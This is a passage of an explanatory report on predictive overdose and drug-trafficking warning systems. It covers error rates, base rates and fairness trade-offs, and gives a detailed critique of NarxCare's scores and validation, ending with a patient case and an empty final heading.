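# Harms of Predictive Warning Systems for Overdose and Drug Trafficking

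## How overdose and trafficking warning systems work and how their errors are counted

Predictive warning systems for overdose and drug trafficking are computer programs that use records about people, places or drug samples to predict problems such as one patient's overdose, a cluster of overdoses in a neighbourhood, a new substance on the street or a car carrying drugs. Doctors, health departments, police forces and border agents in North America use these programs, and they respond to warnings in different ways. A health department may hand out naloxone, the medicine that reverses an opioid overdose, while a border agent may stop and search a driver. Many of the systems give the warning as a risk score, a number that users read as the likelihood of the bad outcome.

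### Overdose deaths and the changing drug supply

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) divides the rise in American opioid deaths into three waves. Increased prescribing of opioid painkillers started the first in the 1990s. Heroin drove the second from 2010, and illegally made fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid, drove the third from 2013. About 806,000 people in the US died of an opioid overdose between 1999 and 2023.

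US overdose deaths from all drugs peaked at almost 108,000 in 2022, according to *Stemming the Tide of the US Overdose Crisis* (Cerdá, Neill and colleagues, 2025), and have since fallen steeply. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 105,007 for 2023 and 79,384 for 2024. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 69,973 for 2025. In August 2026, CDC (2026) put deaths in the twelve months to March 2026 at 67,798, down 12.3% from the year before.

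Overdose deaths are falling unevenly across the country. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, compared counties over the same twelve months and found that deaths fell in 842, rose in 430 and stayed level in 352. Jennings could not determine the trend in nearly half of all counties because CDC withholds any count between one and nine. Anyone predicting overdoses locally has to work with counts this small.

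The mix of drugs has changed even more than the total. CDC's *Drug Overdoses* attributes 47,735 of the 2024 deaths to synthetic opioids other than methadone, mainly fentanyl. Natural and semisynthetic opioids, such as morphine and oxycodone, were involved in 7,989, about one death in ten. A death can be counted in both groups. Pharmacy records therefore give little direct information about the drugs that now cause most overdose deaths, although several of the best-known risk scores began with those records.

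### Persons, places and the drug supply

Software that scores individuals starts with data that institutions already hold on them. NarxCare shows prescribers an on-screen score based on data from prescription drug monitoring programmes (PDMPs), the state databases of every controlled medicine that pharmacies dispense to each patient. Other models use medical records, insurance claims, answers to national surveys or social media posts. Some use a wider range of records. *Integrating human services and criminal justice data with claims data* (2021) describes a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that combines criminal-justice and human-services records with claims from Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Border agents use sightings of vehicles.

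Systems that score places use ambulance calls and past deaths, and police systems also use past drug arrests. They produce a map or a ranked list of neighbourhoods that names no individuals, but residents of highly ranked neighbourhoods encounter the outreach workers or police patrols.

Drug supply monitoring is used to find new substances and changes in old ones. *Early warnings and slow deaths* (Rhodes and Lancaster, 2023) lists seizures, price, purity, hospital reports, poisonings and wastewater among the usual indicators. The idea of an early-warning system entered the drugs field through this kind of monitoring. Such a system collects data on drug use, harm or supply to signal trouble before anyone would otherwise notice it. In 1972, a White House office and the Drug Enforcement Administration set up the Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN) to track drug-related visits to hospital emergency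 departments. The European Union set up a network to detect new psychoactive substances in 1997, after the arrival of ecstasy.

The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal agency, took over DAWN in 1992, closed it at the end of 2011 and did not restart it until 2018. While it was closed, heroin and then fentanyl overtook prescription pills. SAMHSA ended new data collection again from 13 June 2025, according to a notice on its *Drug Abuse Warning Network (DAWN)* page.

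Rhodes and Lancaster doubt that the field needs faster alarms. They point out that US overdose deaths grew roughly exponentially for about forty years, and that a system built to detect sudden outbreaks draws attention to the latest spike and away from slow causes such as deindustrialisation. This is a fair criticism of the systems' purpose, but they expressly leave aside whether the warnings are accurate, and accuracy matters most to a person whom a system has just flagged.

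### Counting the errors

A system that flags people makes a false positive when it flags someone who would have been fine, and a false negative when it misses someone who comes to harm. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag. To judge how far to trust a flag on a particular patient, a doctor needs a third measure, the *positive predictive value* (PPV, or precision), which is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. PPV depends heavily on the *base rate*, how common the outcome is in the population that the system scores.

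In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity to score 100,000 patients, 100 of whom will overdose in the coming year.

| | Will overdose | Will not overdose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 19,980 | 20,060 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 79,920 | 79,940 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The test catches 80 of the 100 people who will overdose, which sounds respectable. But it also flags a fifth of everyone else, and a fifth of 99,900 is 19,980 people. Only 80 of the 20,060 flags are right. That is a PPV of 0.4%, or about 250 wrong flags for each right one. The general formula is:

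PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Raising sensitivity would barely improve the PPV, since a test that caught all 100 overdoses at the same specificity would still have a PPV of only 0.5%. For half the flags to be right while catching 80 overdoses, the insurer's test could produce only 80 false positives, which requires a specificity above 99.9%. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a rule that flagged nobody would be correct for 99.9% of these patients.

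Real scores perform similarly. *Wisdom of the CROUD* (2020) presents a score that doctors could use when a patient first receives an opioid. It predicts opioid use disorder (OUD), the medical diagnosis for harmful, hard-to-control opioid use, which 0.15% of the population had. At a cut-off of 11 points, the score had 51% sensitivity, 81% specificity and a PPV of 0.4%. Raising the cut-off to 23 points increased specificity to 98% and PPV to 1.1% but reduced sensitivity to 13%, so the score missed 87 of every 100 cases. Overdose deaths are rarer, at 23.3 per 100,000 people in 2024. If someone used the invented test to predict these deaths in the general population, fewer than one in a thousand flags would be correct.

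Developers of these models reply, with some justification, that a low PPV is unavoidable when the outcome is rare, and that a score can still sort people usefully. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Algorithms for Predicting Opioid Overdose Risk Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (2019) tested models that learn patterns from the past records of patients on Medicare, the public insurance that mainly serves older Americans. The best had a C statistic above 0.90. The C statistic, also written AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not; guessing would score 0.5. Three-quarters of the patients fell into a low-risk group with almost no overdoses, and more than 90% of those who overdosed were in the remaining quarter. In Allegheny County, the 10% of people with the highest scores included almost 70% of those who overdosed. Even in the invented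 example, a flagged patient is about 16 times as likely to overdose as an unflagged one.

Whether that PPV is good enough depends on what happens after someone is flagged. Offering naloxone to 20,060 people to reach 80 costs little and does hardly any harm. Cutting off the same 20,060 people's painkillers could do far more harm, even though the PPV is identical.

A model can also rank people well and still get the size of the risk wrong. *Calibration* is the match between predicted and actual risk. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example that out of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 20 should have the event. If a model predicted double every patient's true risk, the ranking and the C statistic would be the same as if it had predicted the true risk, but doctors would be acting on numbers twice as high as they should be.

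*External validation* tests a model on people or places other than those it was built on. *A systematic review of machine learning applications* (Ramírez Medina, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 studies that predicted opioid-related harms. Eighteen gave no calibration figures. The reviewers could identify external validation for only five, and for none of the eight models of opioid use disorder. A high C statistic from the hospital or insurer that supplied the training data is weak evidence that a model will perform well elsewhere.

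### Where bias enters

All of these measures compare a prediction with a recorded outcome, so they are only as good as the record. Nobody has a list of everyone who overdoses or sells drugs, so developers use a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one they want to measure. Common proxies are diagnosis codes, ambulance calls and arrests, which exist only if a service or a police officer met the person. A man whose friend revives him at home with naloxone does not appear in the data. Drug arrests show where police made arrests, which may not be where most drugs are sold, and this is the central problem in the Oakland case. Hospital data can also be a poor proxy. SAMHSA's *Supporting Statement A* (2024), which argues for having trained staff read emergency records directly, warns that diagnosis codes produce high percentages of both false positives and false negatives. This bias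 is hard to catch because developers usually test a model against the same proxy they trained it on, so a model that predicts arrests very well will pass even if it predicts drug selling poorly.

Some groups are missing from the data or recorded incorrectly. Cerdá and colleagues note that data on patients in treatment for OUD may reflect risk only among people whom services already reach. Fewer than one in four people with OUD receive medication for it. Black Americans are less likely than white Americans to get evidence-based treatment, although their overdose death rates are among the highest. A model trained on treatment records would therefore have the least data on some of the people at greatest risk. Death certificates also contain errors about race, which lower the recorded death rates of American Indian and Alaska Native people by about 34%, according to CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths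 in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026). That estimate is for deaths in general, and nobody has established the figure for overdoses.

Drug markets and death rates also change after a model is trained. Tanz and colleagues found that in the western states, the share of fentanyl deaths with signs of powder rose by 73.6% between early 2023 and late 2025, while the share with signs of counterfeit pills fell by 72.4%. Powder is generally the stronger form. Fentanyl concentrations in the urine of western patients in addiction treatment fell by 59.3% up to the third quarter of 2024 and then rose by 268.4% over the next two years. They declined in the other three regions. A model that learned the risks of Arizona's pill market would now be applying them to a different market. The national decline in deaths also causes errors. The age-adjusted death rate fell from 31.3 per 100,000 in 2023 to 23.1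 in 2024, so a model that matched the 2023 rate perfectly would, without an update, have predicted over a third too many deaths for 2024.

### Why fair error rates conflict

Even with perfect data, a system generally cannot have both equal false negative rates and equal PPV for two groups with different base rates. A designer might want equal false negative rates so that the system misses the same share of future overdoses in each group, and equal PPV so that a flag indicates the same level of risk in both.

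A second, higher-risk group in the invented example has 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 will overdose. The same test catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 19,800 others. It misses 20% of overdoses in both groups, but its PPV, the share of flagged people who will overdose, is 3.9% in the higher-risk group and 0.4% in the lower-risk one. The designer can raise the cut-off for the lower-risk group to make its flags more reliable, but the test then misses more overdoses in that group, so the two false negative rates are no longer equal.

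There is one escape, and it has a price. Rearranging the definitions gives:

false positive rate = sensitivity × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

If sensitivity and PPV are the same in both groups, the false positive rate must be higher in the group with the higher base rate. In the example, the designer would need a much more accurate test for the lower-risk group, which still caught 80% of overdoses but wrongly flagged only 2% of everyone else. People in the higher-risk group who would not overdose would then be ten times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in the lower-risk group. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

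Base rates differ widely between groups. In 2024 the recorded overdose death rate was 51.6 per 100,000 among American Indian and Alaska Native people and 4.4 among Asian people. Someone therefore has to choose which error rate to equalise across groups, and the sensible choice depends on what a warning leads to. Missed cases matter most if it leads to an offer of treatment, while the false positive rate among drivers who have done nothing matters most if it leads to a roadside search. Where base rates come from arrests, part of the gap between groups may reflect differences in policing, which no choice of error measure can correct.

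### Advisory scores, decisive scores and stigma

*Stigma* means labelling a group and treating its members worse, here people who use drugs or are suspected of it. Because of stigma, a false positive can harm someone before anyone takes formal action. For example, a high score in a patient's file may change how the next doctor interprets a complaint of pain. In its 2024 statement, SAMHSA planned to replace "abuse" in DAWN's name out of concern for the effect of the word itself.

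*Decision support* is software meant to inform a decision that a person makes. A score is advisory when the person who receives it weighs it against other evidence and is free to set it aside. It is decisive when it determines the consequence, either because a rule requires it or because in practice nobody departs from the score. *Automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, can turn an advisory score into a decisive one without any change in the rules. With a PPV of 0.4%, a doctor who treated every flag as correct would be wrong about 249 times out of 250.

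Human review can also catch fewer errors than it seems to. In the same 2024 statement, SAMHSA proposed letting hospitals submit their emergency records for software to read. The software would flag visits that looked drug-related, and a trained staff member would then decide whether each one belonged in DAWN. Staff would never see the visits the software didn't flag, so the software alone would exclude them. Whenever a score determines which cases a person reviews, the reviewer can remove false positives but can't find false negatives.

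## NarxCare: how the score is calculated and what its validation shows

NarxCare turns a patient's PDMP record into three-digit scores, which doctors and pharmacists see when they look the patient up. Bamboo Health, formerly Appriss Health, sells it mainly to state governments, hospitals and pharmacy chains. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy chains use it, according to the company's *NarxCare Frequently Asked Questions*. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a higher figure, 44 of 54 monitoring programmes. That figure probably also counts contracts to run the underlying databases, which Bamboo Health does for more than 40 states and territories.

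State law often requires a prescriber to check the PDMP before prescribing a controlled medicine, and opening NarxCare can satisfy that duty. Many clinicians therefore see the scores without having asked for them. *Paths Forward for Clinicians Amidst the Rise of Unregulated Clinical Decision Support* (Buonora, Axson and colleagues, 2023) reports that some hospital systems show the scores next to the patient's height, weight and allergies. It also cites the company's promotional claim that NarxCare could affect over a billion patient visits a year.

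A raw PDMP record is a long list of dates, drugs, doses, prescribers and pharmacies, and a doctor may have only a few minutes to read it. NarxCare displays the list as a coloured timeline on which overlapping prescriptions are easy to spot. It also adds two kinds of score, which both run from 000 to 999 but are not comparable with each other. The Narx Scores summarise how much of a drug type the patient has received, and from how many sources. The Overdose Risk Score (ORS) measures how closely the patient resembles people who died of an overdose.

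### How a Narx Score reaches 632

Each patient gets separate Narx Scores for narcotics (opioids), sedatives and stimulants. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) uses a sample patient to show how the narcotic score is calculated. The program begins by totaling the patient's prescribers, pharmacies, doses and days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped. It does this for the past two months, six months, year and two years. Opioid doses are in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), which put different opioids on one scale, and sedative doses are in a similar unit based on the drug lorazepam.

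Next, the program converts each count to a value between 0 and 99. This value is roughly the patient's percentile among everyone in the home state's PDMP, so the same prescriptions could produce different scores in two states. In the manual's illustration, 160 MME in 60 days converts to 20, 1,050 MME to 65 and 4,800 MME to 90. The patient with 4,800 MME received more than four times as much as the patient with 1,050 MME, but their value is only 25 points higher.

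The table shows the sample patient's raw counts, each followed by its converted value.

| | 60 days | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | Average value | Weight | Average × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribers | 6 → 85 | 9 → 76 | 15 → 84 | 15 → 64 | 77 | 1 | 77 |
| Pharmacies | 4 → 78 | 4 → 56 | 6 → 62 | 6 → 49 | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Opioid dose (MME) | 1,640 → 74 | 5,408 → 87 | 7,358 → 88 | 7,364 → 87 | 84 | 3 | 252 |
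| Sedative dose | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlapping days | 17 → 41 | 55 → 70 | 65 → 64 | 65 → 52 | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | | | | | | 8 | 504 |

Dividing 504 by the total weight of 8 gives 63, the first two digits of the score. The last digit is the number of active prescriptions, here two, so the score is 632. In the state the company used as its reference, only about 1% of patients scored 600 or more.

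Recent events count for more because they fall inside all four time windows. In the manual's sample tables, one prescriber seen last month adds 19, 12, 8 and 6 points to the four windows, an average of about 11. One seen eighteen months ago adds 6 points to the two-year window alone, an average of 1.5. A reader could not reproduce the 632 from the manual's tables, because the top row of the sample dose table is "120 or more" MME, worth 26 points over two months, but 1,640 MME adds 74 points in the worked example.

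Dose carries half the total weight, so it can raise the scores of patients who do everything their doctors ask. If the sample patient had received the same opioids from one prescriber and one pharmacy, with no overlaps, the weighted total would be 279 and the score would still be around 350. A patient with the original prescribers, pharmacies and overlaps but very small doses would also score in the 300s. Bamboo Health acknowledges that different patterns can produce the same score and that telling them apart requires the underlying record. It intends patients on large doses who follow the guidelines to score between 200 and 500.

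Two other design choices can mislead someone who reads only the number. First, sedatives count towards the narcotic score. Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) describes a 46-year-old woman who takes benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, for anxiety. Her narcotic score is 30, although no pharmacy has ever dispensed a narcotic to her. The company calls this an "awareness value", meant to remind prescribers that the two drug types are dangerous together. Second, when the program lacks data it needs, it shows what looks like three zeros, which is also the score of a teenager who has never received a controlled medicine.

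There is little evidence that Narx Scores identify people at risk. Buonora and colleagues trace the company's claim of better patient outcomes to one study, which used a year of data from Ohio and Indiana. Its researchers compared the scores with patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use and found a 17% false positive rate and a 13% false negative rate. Agreement beyond chance was 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A questionnaire can reveal risky drug use, but it doesn't record overdoses, and Buonora and colleagues knew of no published study that had tested Narx Scores against such outcomes. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* quotes a more favourable peer-reviewed finding that the score could be a useful first screen for opioid risk.

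### How the Overdose Risk Score works

The ORS comes from logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the patient belongs to the group that died, the x terms are the patient's inputs, and the b terms are weights estimated from past patients' data.

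The training data came from one Midwestern state and covered 2013 to 2016. Bamboo Health took just over 5,000 people whose deaths an autopsy had confirmed as unintentional overdoses. It compared them with about 500,000 patients who had received controlled medicines over the same period and had not died of an overdose. Researchers often use this case-control design for rare outcomes because it guarantees enough cases. But the developers decide how many comparison patients to include for each death. As a result, p is not a patient's real risk unless they correct it for the true death rate, and an ORS of 320 does not mean a 32% or 3.2% chance of dying.

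Version 1 of the score had nine inputs, all measures of doses, prescribers or pharmacies. Total MME over the past year had the most weight, about 25% to 30%. In late 2023 the company updated its manual to describe version 2, which has ten inputs and distributes the weight very differently.

| Version 2 input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Past medication for opioid use disorder (MOUD) | 30.41% |
| Number of "high-risk" prescriptions filled in the past year | 18.92% |
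| Male gender | 15.82% |
| Number of pharmacies that filled opioids or sedatives in the past year | 10.10% |
| Age, with the most weight on middle age | under 1% to 6.28% |
| Overlapping opioid or sedative prescriptions in the past year | 6.05% |
| More than six opioid prescriptions filled in the past year | 4.92% |
| Overlap of opioids with benzodiazepines | under 1% |
| Days' supply of short-acting opioids in the past year | under 1% |
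| Pattern of long-term opioid use, which lowers the score | under 1% |

These percentages are relative weights. Bamboo Health does not give the b values or the rule for converting the model's output to the 000–999 scale in the manual. A doctor can therefore see which inputs matter most but cannot calculate a patient's score.

Gender and age carry so much weight that a patient can have a middling score without ever having received an opioid. In one of the manual's examples, a 56-year-old man whose only controlled medicine in the past year was a single prescription for testosterone scores 320. The prescription puts him in the database, but testosterone is not an input to the model, which scores him for being a man in his fifties. A 33-year-old man who filled four benzodiazepine prescriptions in two years, using two pharmacies, scores 380.

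Men die of overdoses more often than women, so it is reasonable for a model to include gender. But Bamboo Health describes the training sample as matched by age and gender, which normally means choosing survivors with the same mix of ages and genders as the people who died. A model can't learn from such a sample that men are at greater risk, because the share of men is the same in both groups. The matching may have been loose, or the company may have added the weights in some other way, but the manual contains no explanation.

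### Why addiction treatment raises the score

The most heavily weighted input in version 2 is a history of medication for opioid use disorder, a treatment that lowers the risk of death. Buprenorphine, one of the main medicines for the disorder, is also on the list of "high-risk" prescriptions, the second-heaviest input. A patient taking it for addiction therefore scores on both inputs, which together make up 49% of the weight.

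There is a statistical case for counting buprenorphine treatment as a sign of higher risk. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients in a PDMP dies of an overdose each year, compared with 20 in 1,000 people with untreated OUD, and that treatment halves the latter rate to 10. A patient on buprenorphine is then half as likely to die of an overdose as the same patient without it, but still ten times as likely as the average person in the database, who may have filled one prescription after a tooth extraction. PDMPs record no diagnoses, so treatment is the clearest sign of OUD available to the model. A model that left it out would score many of the most vulnerable patients too low.

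Even when the score correctly identifies a high-risk patient, a doctor may mistake the listed "contributing factors" for causes, especially on a screen that groups buprenorphine with fentanyl patches. Stopping buprenorphine for that reason would increase the danger. The study that Bamboo Health cites in support of the MOUD input is, judging by its title, about overdoses and other outcomes after patients stop long-term buprenorphine. The on-screen MOUD factor is a yes or no for the most recent year. If the model uses the same window, a patient who quits treatment will have a lower score a year later, when the real risk may well be higher.

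Version 1 also raised the scores of treated patients, but in a cruder way, by adding the MME of addiction medicines to the patient's total opioid dose. Buprenorphine can have a high MME. The effect grew as treatment became more common. In the 2013–2016 data, 7% of the people who died had used MOUD, compared with 23% in data from another state for 2017–2023. Bamboo Health told clinicians to keep this effect in mind and check the prescription details.

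### Checking the published accuracy figures

Bamboo Health published the sensitivity, specificity and precision (PPV) of each version, first in the training state and then in a second state. In the training state, version 1 had 57% sensitivity, 81% specificity and 75% precision. With that sensitivity and specificity, three out of four flagged patients would have died only if half the sample died. A sample of 100 deaths and 100 survivors would produce 57 correct flags and 19 wrong ones, and 57 out of 76 is 75%.

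In the company's table, however, 5,247 people died and 525,247 did not, a death rate of 1%. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity give a precision of 2.9%, so about 34 of every 35 flags would be wrong. The company's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who did not die, is 66%, which also fits a half-and-half sample. At the real proportions it would be above 99%, so the balanced sample understates this measure while overstating precision.

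The next table repeats the check for all four sets of figures. The first three rows come from Bamboo Health, and the rest are calculated from its tables. The C statistics are approximate because those tables give only the number of people in each broad score band.

| | Version 1, training state | Version 1, second state | Version 2, training state | Version 2, second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
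| Stated sensitivity | 57% | 63% | 71% | 75% |
| Stated specificity | 81% | 41% | 79% | 73% |
| Stated precision | 75% | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Share of the sample who died | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Precision at that death rate | 2.9% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| Approximate C statistic | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Even these lower figures are probably higher than the score's precision in everyday use. The company chose how many survivors to include, and the resulting death rate of 1% is about forty times the national rate of drug overdose deaths. If one PDMP patient in a thousand dies of an overdose in a year, precision would be about 0.3%, based on version 2's training figures.

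The odds ratios in the same documents can sound alarming even for score bands in which few patients died. Each ratio compares the odds of death in one band with the odds in the lowest band. For version 2 in the training state, 0.8% of patients scoring in the 300s died, slightly below the average for the whole sample. This band, which includes the man with the testosterone prescription, still has an odds ratio of 14.3 because hardly anyone in the lowest band died.

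The top of the scale separated people well in the training state. Among those with a version 2 score of 600 or more, 20% had died, and among those in the highest band, 800 and above, a third had. A clinic with naloxone to hand out and limited staff time could make good use of that ranking if it worked on new patients.

### Performance in a second state

Bamboo Health tested both versions outside the training state. The second sample included about 400 people who died and 32,000 who did not, and covered 2017 to 2023. By the company's figures, Version 1 had 63% sensitivity and 41% specificity, so it flagged 63% of the people who died and 59% of those who survived. This is little better than chance, because flagging 59% of patients at random would have caught almost as many deaths. Of the roughly 400 people who died, 210 had scored below 200, in the lowest band.

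The score bands give a little more information than that single cut-off. About 4% of people who scored 500 or more had died, compared with 1% of those below 200. But the high scorers accounted for only 35 of the 400 deaths.

Bamboo Health plausibly explained that illicit opioids, which PDMPs do not track, had become a much larger cause of death since the training period, and that wider use of MOUD had distorted the dose inputs. The company encouraged customers to ask about switching to version 2, which it had been developing since 2021.

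Version 2 has a reported sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 73% in the second state, but the company's table of score bands does not support the specificity figure. If both figures are right, Version 2 appears to fix the problem.

| ORS (version 2, second state) | Died | Did not die | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000–199 | 20 | 5,500 | 0.4% |
| 200–299 | 80 | 5,700 | 1.4% |
| 300–399 | 180 | 13,100 | 1.4% |
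| 400–499 | 90 | 5,200 | 1.7% |
| 500–999 | 30 | 1,700 | 1.7% |

A cut-off of 300 flags 300 of the 400 people who died (75%). It also flags 20,000 of the 31,200 who survived, a specificity of about 36%. Of the 20,300 people flagged, 1.5% had died, barely more than the 1.3% of the whole sample. This cut-off would also flag the man with the testosterone prescription.

A mistake in the table or the summary figures is a likelier explanation for the gap of 37 percentage points than a slightly higher cut-off. A higher cut-off could produce the 73% only if about 88% of the survivors in the 300s scored lower than all 180 people in that band who died. This is very unlikely, because the death rate hardly changes between scores of 200 and 999. Bamboo Health rounded the counts to protect anonymity, but rounding can't account for a gap this large.

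In the second state, death rates barely differed among people who scored above 200. Those who scored 500 or more died at about 1.3 times the rate of people in the 200s, compared with about 40 times in the training state. Few people in the second sample scored 500 or more, as Bamboo Health cautions, but the band from 400 to 499 contains 90 deaths and shows the same pattern. The most useful part of version 2 may be its lowest band. People who scored below 200 died at less than a third of the average rate, although they made up only 17.5% of the sample.

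The age of the data probably explains some of this. The company changed the model's inputs for version 2 but seems to have trained it on the same deaths from 2013 to 2016, since the totals in the training table are identical to those for version 1. Prescription opioids played a larger part in overdose deaths in that period. The training figures may also be too high because the company appears to have scored the same people it used to train the model.

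Independent evidence on NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score is limited. McElfresh and colleagues found three public studies, all on small groups of patients in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan. The score somewhat predicted opioid-related outcomes, about as well as simpler "red flag" rules such as counting prescribers. None of the studies reported results by subgroup.

### An outside attempt to rebuild the score

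*Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the ORS. The team, led by Sherry Yun Wang of Chapman University, followed the company's 2023 description of version 1 and applied it to two datasets. One was California's PDMP for 2010 to 2023, with about 17.9 million observations for training and 6.7 million for testing. The other was a national database of commercial and Medicare Advantage insurance claims for 2006 to 2022, with about a million observations for training.

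The team trained logistic regressions, as Bamboo Health had, and several types of model that are more flexible, including neural networks. It also tried adding age, gender and neighbourhood data such as income and education, and used techniques that help a model learn from rare outcomes. Precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the company's 0.75. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, compared with the company's 0.65.

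Wang and colleagues suggest that the company may have used undisclosed inputs or processing steps. They also raise possible data leakage, in which information about the outcome slips into the inputs. They do not claim that NarxCare's scores are wrong, and they list several obstacles to a direct comparison. The largest is that none of their models predicted overdose deaths. The models predicted starting MOUD, as a proxy for OUD, in the California data and a diagnosis code for any opioid-related harm in the insurance data. The published list of rebuilt inputs also leaves out version 1's two measures of sedative dose, and the insurance data did not identify pharmacies.

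Differences in how common the outcome was are a simpler explanation, and they account for most of the gap. The company's 0.75 appears to come from a sample in which half the people had died, whereas the outcome occurred in about 1% of Wang's California patients and about 11% of the insurance sample. If version 1 had exactly its advertised sensitivity and specificity, its precision would be about 0.03 at the 1% rate and 0.27 at the 11% rate, and its F1 scores would be about 0.06 and 0.37. All four numbers fall within the ranges that Wang and colleagues found. Their rebuilt models may have performed about as well as the original, so the low precision is weak evidence of a hidden ingredient.

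The study's criticism of secrecy holds despite this objection. Bamboo Health has not released the b values, the patient data or the code, so Wang's team had to guess at the model and could not find out why its numbers differed. Fernandes (2026), in *Dr. Sherry Wang's Research Raises Questions About a Widely Used Opioid Risk*, a summary on Chapman University's website, overstates the team's access by saying that the researchers used "NarxCare's own data". They had only its published specification. The team also tested version 1 more than two years after Bamboo Health began moving customers to version 2.

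### The company's account of its product

Bamboo Health rejects the description of NarxCare as a black box. It states in its FAQ that it gives clients comprehensive information, including the inputs and their weights. It was less open in 2023, when it did not share the formula with KFF Health News or answer questions about the accuracy of the ORS, although it said that it continued to review and validate the algorithm. Its disclosures since then, which are more than many sellers of clinical software publish, made the calculations above possible.

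Bamboo Health also denies that NarxCare contains criminal records, medical claims or electronic health records. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, states that the company has admitted to including electronic health records. The published formulas support the company's denial, since they use only data that a PDMP holds. Buonora and colleagues note that a 2020 state user manual described plans to add other data sources, which may be one origin of the belief. The company says the analytics also exclude race, ethnicity, insurance status and payment method. That rules out using them directly, but pharmacy and prescriber counts can still differ between groups for reasons unrelated to drug misuse.

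Bamboo Health replies that the ORS "does not predict" whether a patient will die of an overdose, now or in the future. The company used to describe the score differently. When it publicised a favourable study in 2021, its president, Rob Cohen, said that NarxCare helped clinicians assess a patient's risk of unintentional overdose death. Its product sheet *NarxCare* (2022) listed the ORS under "predictive risk scores". Appriss Health's *About NarxCare*, a patient leaflet on the Florida health department's website, defined the ORS as a number corresponding to the patient's risk of unintentional overdose. As late as September 2023, Bamboo Health called the score an indicator of the "likelihood" of unintentional overdose death and "more predictive than any one factor". By November 2024 the manual called it a "relational summary score" that measures correlation, but the standard screen was still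 titled "Overdose Risk Score".

The new wording is partly right. A case-control model produces no usable probability for an individual, and the ORS omits mental illness, lung disease and previous overdoses, all of which the company lists as relevant. Still, Bamboo Health trained the model to distinguish people who died from people who did not, and it advertises the model's precision and recall, which measure how well it predicts. If the score does not help identify who will overdose, a doctor has little reason to look at it. The wording may also matter legally, since US regulators treat some risk-scoring software as a medical device.

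The company's advice to clinicians has been more consistent. Throughout its documents, it tells them not to use the scores as the sole justification for giving or refusing a medicine, and describes the scores as a prompt to read the full record. McElfresh and colleagues found the guidance less clear in 2023, when marketing materials presented the ORS as a way to raise awareness but user guides recommended particular actions for particular score ranges. They also found that nobody had tested how showing clinicians the score affects patients, although some patients report that clinicians have refused them pain medicine because of it.

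## Who gets a high NarxCare score and what happens to them

*The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (Maia Szalavitz, WIRED, 2021) describes a 32-year-old graduate student in Michigan, identified only by her middle name, Kathryn, who went to hospital in July 2020 with severe pain from endometriosis. Doctors kept her in for observation and gave her intravenous opioids. On the fourth day a staff member told her she would get no more, saying that she might not be aware "of how high some scores are in your chart" and that she obviously needed help "that is not pain-related". The hospital sent her home still in pain. About two weeks later her gynaecologist's office wrote to end its relationship with her, citing "a report from the NarxCare database".

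Kathryn had not been going from doctor to doctor for opioids. The only other physician she saw was a psychiatrist. After reading other patients' accounts online, she came to suspect that her two dogs' prescriptions had raised her score. Vets had prescribed them opioids, benzodiazepines and barbiturates, and an animal's prescriptions go into the PDMP under its owner's name. Dogs can need large doses of benzodiazepines, so her record may have looked as if she were getting heavy doses from several doctors.

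The letter is good evidence that NarxCare contributed to the dismissal. But a NarxCare report lists prescriptions as well as scores, so it's unclear whether the prescriptions or the scores alarmed the gynaecologist. The explanation about the dogs is Kathryn's own inference. WIRED did not publish her scores or the records behind them, and Appriss (now Bamboo Health) said that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise an owner's score.

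The formula in the company's 2024 manual makes her theory plausible, although the number of vets would hardly matter. One extra prescriber in the past month adds only about 14 points to a narcotic score, while large doses can add far more. Kathryn's own medicines may also have contributed, since she took a benzodiazepine for post-traumatic stress disorder and an opioid for pain, and overlaps between prescribers raise the score. Some later accounts, including the philosopher Giorgia Pozzi's *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), treat the sick pets as the established cause.

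### Other patients' accounts

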